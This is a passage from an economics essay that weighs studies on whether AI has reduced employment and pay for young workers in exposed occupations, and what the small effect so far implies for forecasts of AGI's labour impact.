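The gap may also be much smaller outside ADP's clients. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. In ADP's records over a comparable period, it was 13.2 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of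 this difference. If the survey is right, many young people who might have joined a bank went to work for a hospital or a city government instead.

Official payroll records give some support to the ADP result. In the Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) compares industries in each state by how exposed they are to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, but it held steady in less exposed industries. The fall came mainly from a drop in hiring, as in the ADP study. Tucker also finds some signs of shifts that began around the pandemic, and estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the decline.

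In Tucker's data, hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. This timing could equally be evidence for or against AI as the cause, though it is often taken as evidence for it. Even in 2024, Americans used generative AI in only a small fraction of their working hours, so it is hard to see how AI could have done enough work in early 2023 to replace many graduates. Employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, or something else may have happened at about the same time.

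Job advertisements show a similar pattern. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Dodini and Smith compare occupations within the same industry in Texas. By early 2025, postings had fallen by about 8% for each additional ten percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate. They estimate that this reduced total online postings in Texas by 2.6% in 2025.

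Dodini and Smith also find that established firms cut back about as much as the market as a whole, so new firms that need fewer people are not the main reason. Job postings are a noisy measure. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 40% in July and 29% in September, and the threat from AI is unlikely to have fallen that much in two months.

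### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale studied the whole workforce and found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. The finding is therefore good evidence against large job losses up to the summer of 2025, but weak evidence on whether 1% of jobs were affected. The data also predate AI agents that can reliably do several hours of work.

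Unemployment has not risen noticeably in exposed occupations either. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured exposure by how much people use the company's Claude models for the tasks in each job, giving more weight to uses in which AI does the whole task. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure, using the government's household survey, and found that the gap in unemployment had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

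Anthropic's researchers estimate that their method would detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. They would have noticed if unemployment among the most exposed workers had doubled, as national unemployment did in the recession of 2007–2009, because that would have raised it from 3% to 6%. For workers aged 22 to 25, they found a 14% fall in the rate at which people started new jobs in exposed occupations, though it was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, but this result doesn't flatter the company, and it points in the same direction as the ADP study.

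Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among the group that people worry about most, graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

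Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. This added nearly two points to the unemployment rate but didn't change the conclusion. However, the sample is small. If the country has four million such graduates, the survey reaches only about 1,200 of them a month. By a rough calculation, even three months of data would usually miss a rise of less than about two points.

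Most of these studies infer who is affected by AI from people's occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Adopting chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%.

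The Danish study found that early-career jobs had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but that firms that adopted AI were not driving the decline. This result is the hardest to reconcile with an AI explanation of the ADP gap, because if AI were replacing young workers, the firms using it ought to be the ones hiring fewer of them.

### How all of these results can be true

The studies measure different things in different people.

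| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Data up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 |
| Tucker | Employment and hiring | Young people in more and less exposed industries | Mid-2025 |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Mix of occupations | The whole workforce, over time | Summer 2025 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment and hiring | Workers in the most exposed occupations and in unexposed ones | Early 2026 |
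| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | August 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours | Danish chatbot users and similar non-users | December 2024 |

Employment in exposed occupations can fall without a rise in unemployment. A graduate who can't find a job in accounting may take one in a hospital, stay at university or stop looking. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. Studies of unemployment would therefore find little even if the ADP gap were real and entirely due to AI. The graduate might still be worse off if the hospital job pays less or offers no chance of advancement.

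The dates of the data also affect the comparison. The Danish records stop in 2024, when most people were using chatbots to help with their work rather than agents to do it. The American gap was smaller in 2024 than it was later.

The Danish finding about adopting firms is harder to explain away. AI may affect hiring even at firms that don't use it, for instance because they lose customers to firms that do or expect to need fewer juniors soon. Denmark may also differ from other countries. The simplest explanation is that something other than AI caused most of the decline, and many economists think they have identified the cause.

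Remote work is the leading possible explanation, other than AI, for the weak job market for young graduates. Companies may be reluctant to hire beginners for remote jobs, where nobody sits next to them to teach them. Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The same article describes a New York Fed analysis that linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI didn't explain it. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people can do a job remotely.

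Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap also exists in jobs that are hard to do from home, where the exposed workers include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. They also find that employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states probably also have more technology companies and more remote workers.

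The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a different objection. Unemployment rose over the last three years for young people without degrees as well as for young graduates, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests that much of the trouble in the youth job market comes from a general shortage of openings. But such a shortage doesn't explain why young workers' jobs shifted so sharply from exposed occupations to others.

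The evidence best fits a modest effect of AI on entry-level hiring, on top of losses from remote work, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and high interest rates. AI could explain anywhere from a small part to most of the 19%. It seems unlikely to explain none of it, because neither interest rates nor remote work obviously explains why the losses are concentrated where AI does the task for the user.

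### Pay in exposed occupations

Pay in the industries most exposed to AI has kept up with pay nationally, though employment has not. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Dallas Fed, February 2026) reports that employment in the most exposed tenth of industries had fallen by 1% since autumn 2022, while total employment had grown by 2.5%. Average weekly pay in those industries had risen by 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% and pay rose by 16.7%.

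If AI were simply replacing people, pay and employment should both have fallen. One reason average pay hasn't fallen may be that the average rises when lower-paid workers leave, as happened in 2020. If a firm with eight senior accountants on $90,000 and two juniors on $50,000 doesn't replace a junior who leaves, its average pay rises by 4%. An effect of that size would more than account for the one-point difference in pay growth between exposed industries and the rest, but not for the larger difference in computer systems design.

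Davis suggests that AI replaces what people learn from books and makes what they learn from experience more valuable. To test this, he calculated the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners in 205 occupations. The median is 40%. In occupations where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with wages growing 0.28 percentage points a year more slowly. In occupations at the median, the association was indistinguishable from zero. Where the pay gap is largest, the same increase in exposure was associated with wages growing about 0.2 points a year faster.

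These are small correlations. A worker in one of the worst-affected occupations would be about 3% worse off after ten years. In these occupations, which include fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, experienced workers earn less than 10% more than inexperienced ones. AI exposure is generally higher in occupations where experience raises pay more, so the losses are mostly in jobs with little exposure to AI.

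With ADP's records, researchers can separate changes in pay from changes in who is employed. Among people who stayed at the same firm, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, for older and younger workers alike. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure. Any differences in pay were small compared with the gap in employment. But ADP's figures cover only base salary, so they would miss a cut in bonuses or shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

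In Denmark, 98% of the people who used AI said it had made no difference to their earnings, and official records also show no effect. That holds for daily users and for people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The only users who did better were those who changed occupation, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People who change jobs often do so for a raise, so AI may have had little to do with it. Comparing users with non-users, like comparing occupations, would miss any fall in pay that both groups shared.

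There are hints of lower pay for young people. Tucker finds that earnings growth slowed slightly for early-career workers in the most exposed industries. Dodini and Smith say that state records suggest AI has affected the earnings of recent graduates in Texas, but they give no figure.

Employers rarely cut salaries, so hiring has unsurprisingly changed before pay. Flat pay in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether demand for workers exposed to AI has fallen.

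### What a small effect so far implies

The Harvard economist Doug Elmendorf thinks we can learn little from early data about what AI will do five to fifteen years from now. To see why he could be right, suppose AI has raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points in 2026, which is far too little for any survey to detect. The table shows how large the effect becomes if it grows by 0.1 points a year and if it doubles every year.

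| Year | Grows by 0.1 points a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2030 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2032 | 0.7 | 6.4 |

The national unemployment rate in 2028 would not be enough to tell the two apart. Anthropic's scenarios are just as hard to tell apart at first, so today's data fit both the modest and the extreme one.

The opposing view is that the slow change so far is evidence that change will remain slow. AI has improved enormously since 2022, but it has displaced fewer workers than some of the people building it expected. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now. On this view, people who expect dramatic effects in the next few years should explain what will change, since four years of rapid progress have had so little effect on employment. The record so far fits Berger's expectation that the labour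 market will adjust over decades.

Which view is right depends on why the effect has been small. If AI wasn't good enough to do people's jobs, we can infer almost nothing about AGI from the small effect, because AGI by definition could do them. If AI was good enough and employers were slow to use it, the same slowness would probably delay the effects of AGI too.

Some evidence suggests that the effects are arriving slowly. Massenkoff and McCrory report that language models could in theory double the speed of 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while Claude was covering only 33% of them. The true gap between possible and actual use must be smaller, because people also use other AI models. But making a task faster is much easier than replacing the person who does it. In Danish workplaces that encouraged AI, paid for it and trained people to use it, 93% of workers adopted it,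 but pay and hours still didn't change, so low adoption wasn't the obstacle there. Chatbots in 2024 mostly helped people with their work, and people used the time saved to do more work.

The cause of the 19% shortfall among young workers in the ADP data matters more for predicting when AGI's effects will appear than the national unemployment rate does. If AI caused most of the shortfall, employers cut hiring within three years of getting a technology that could do only part of a beginner's job. That would be strong evidence against a deployment lag of twenty years for desk work. If remote work caused it, there is still no clear case of AI reducing employment in a whole class of jobs, and the history of electricity remains a reasonable guide.

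Most of these data are also too old to show the effects of the newest AI. Agents that could reliably finish four-hour tasks appeared only in early 2026. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms said they were cutting because of it. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI, but Fairlie and Wu also think 2026 may be the first year in which AI use was widespread enough to have a detectable effect on graduates. If so, their data for three summer months are nearly the only relevant data on graduates, and they show no significant rise in unemployment.

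Neither imaginary forecaster from the first calculation expected AGI before 2030, so both would have expected to see about this much by now. The data so far are mainly evidence against the prediction that today's AI would cause mass unemployment within a year or two of 2025. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's prediction, because its range runs to 2030.

If the young workers' shortfall kept widening by four points a year, it would reach about 35% by the middle of 2030. Faster widening, or a similar gap among accountants in their thirties, would be much better evidence that AI is the cause, because economists would expect neither from the end of a hiring boom. In June 2026, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two fifths of occupations was still about 10% higher than when ChatGPT came out.
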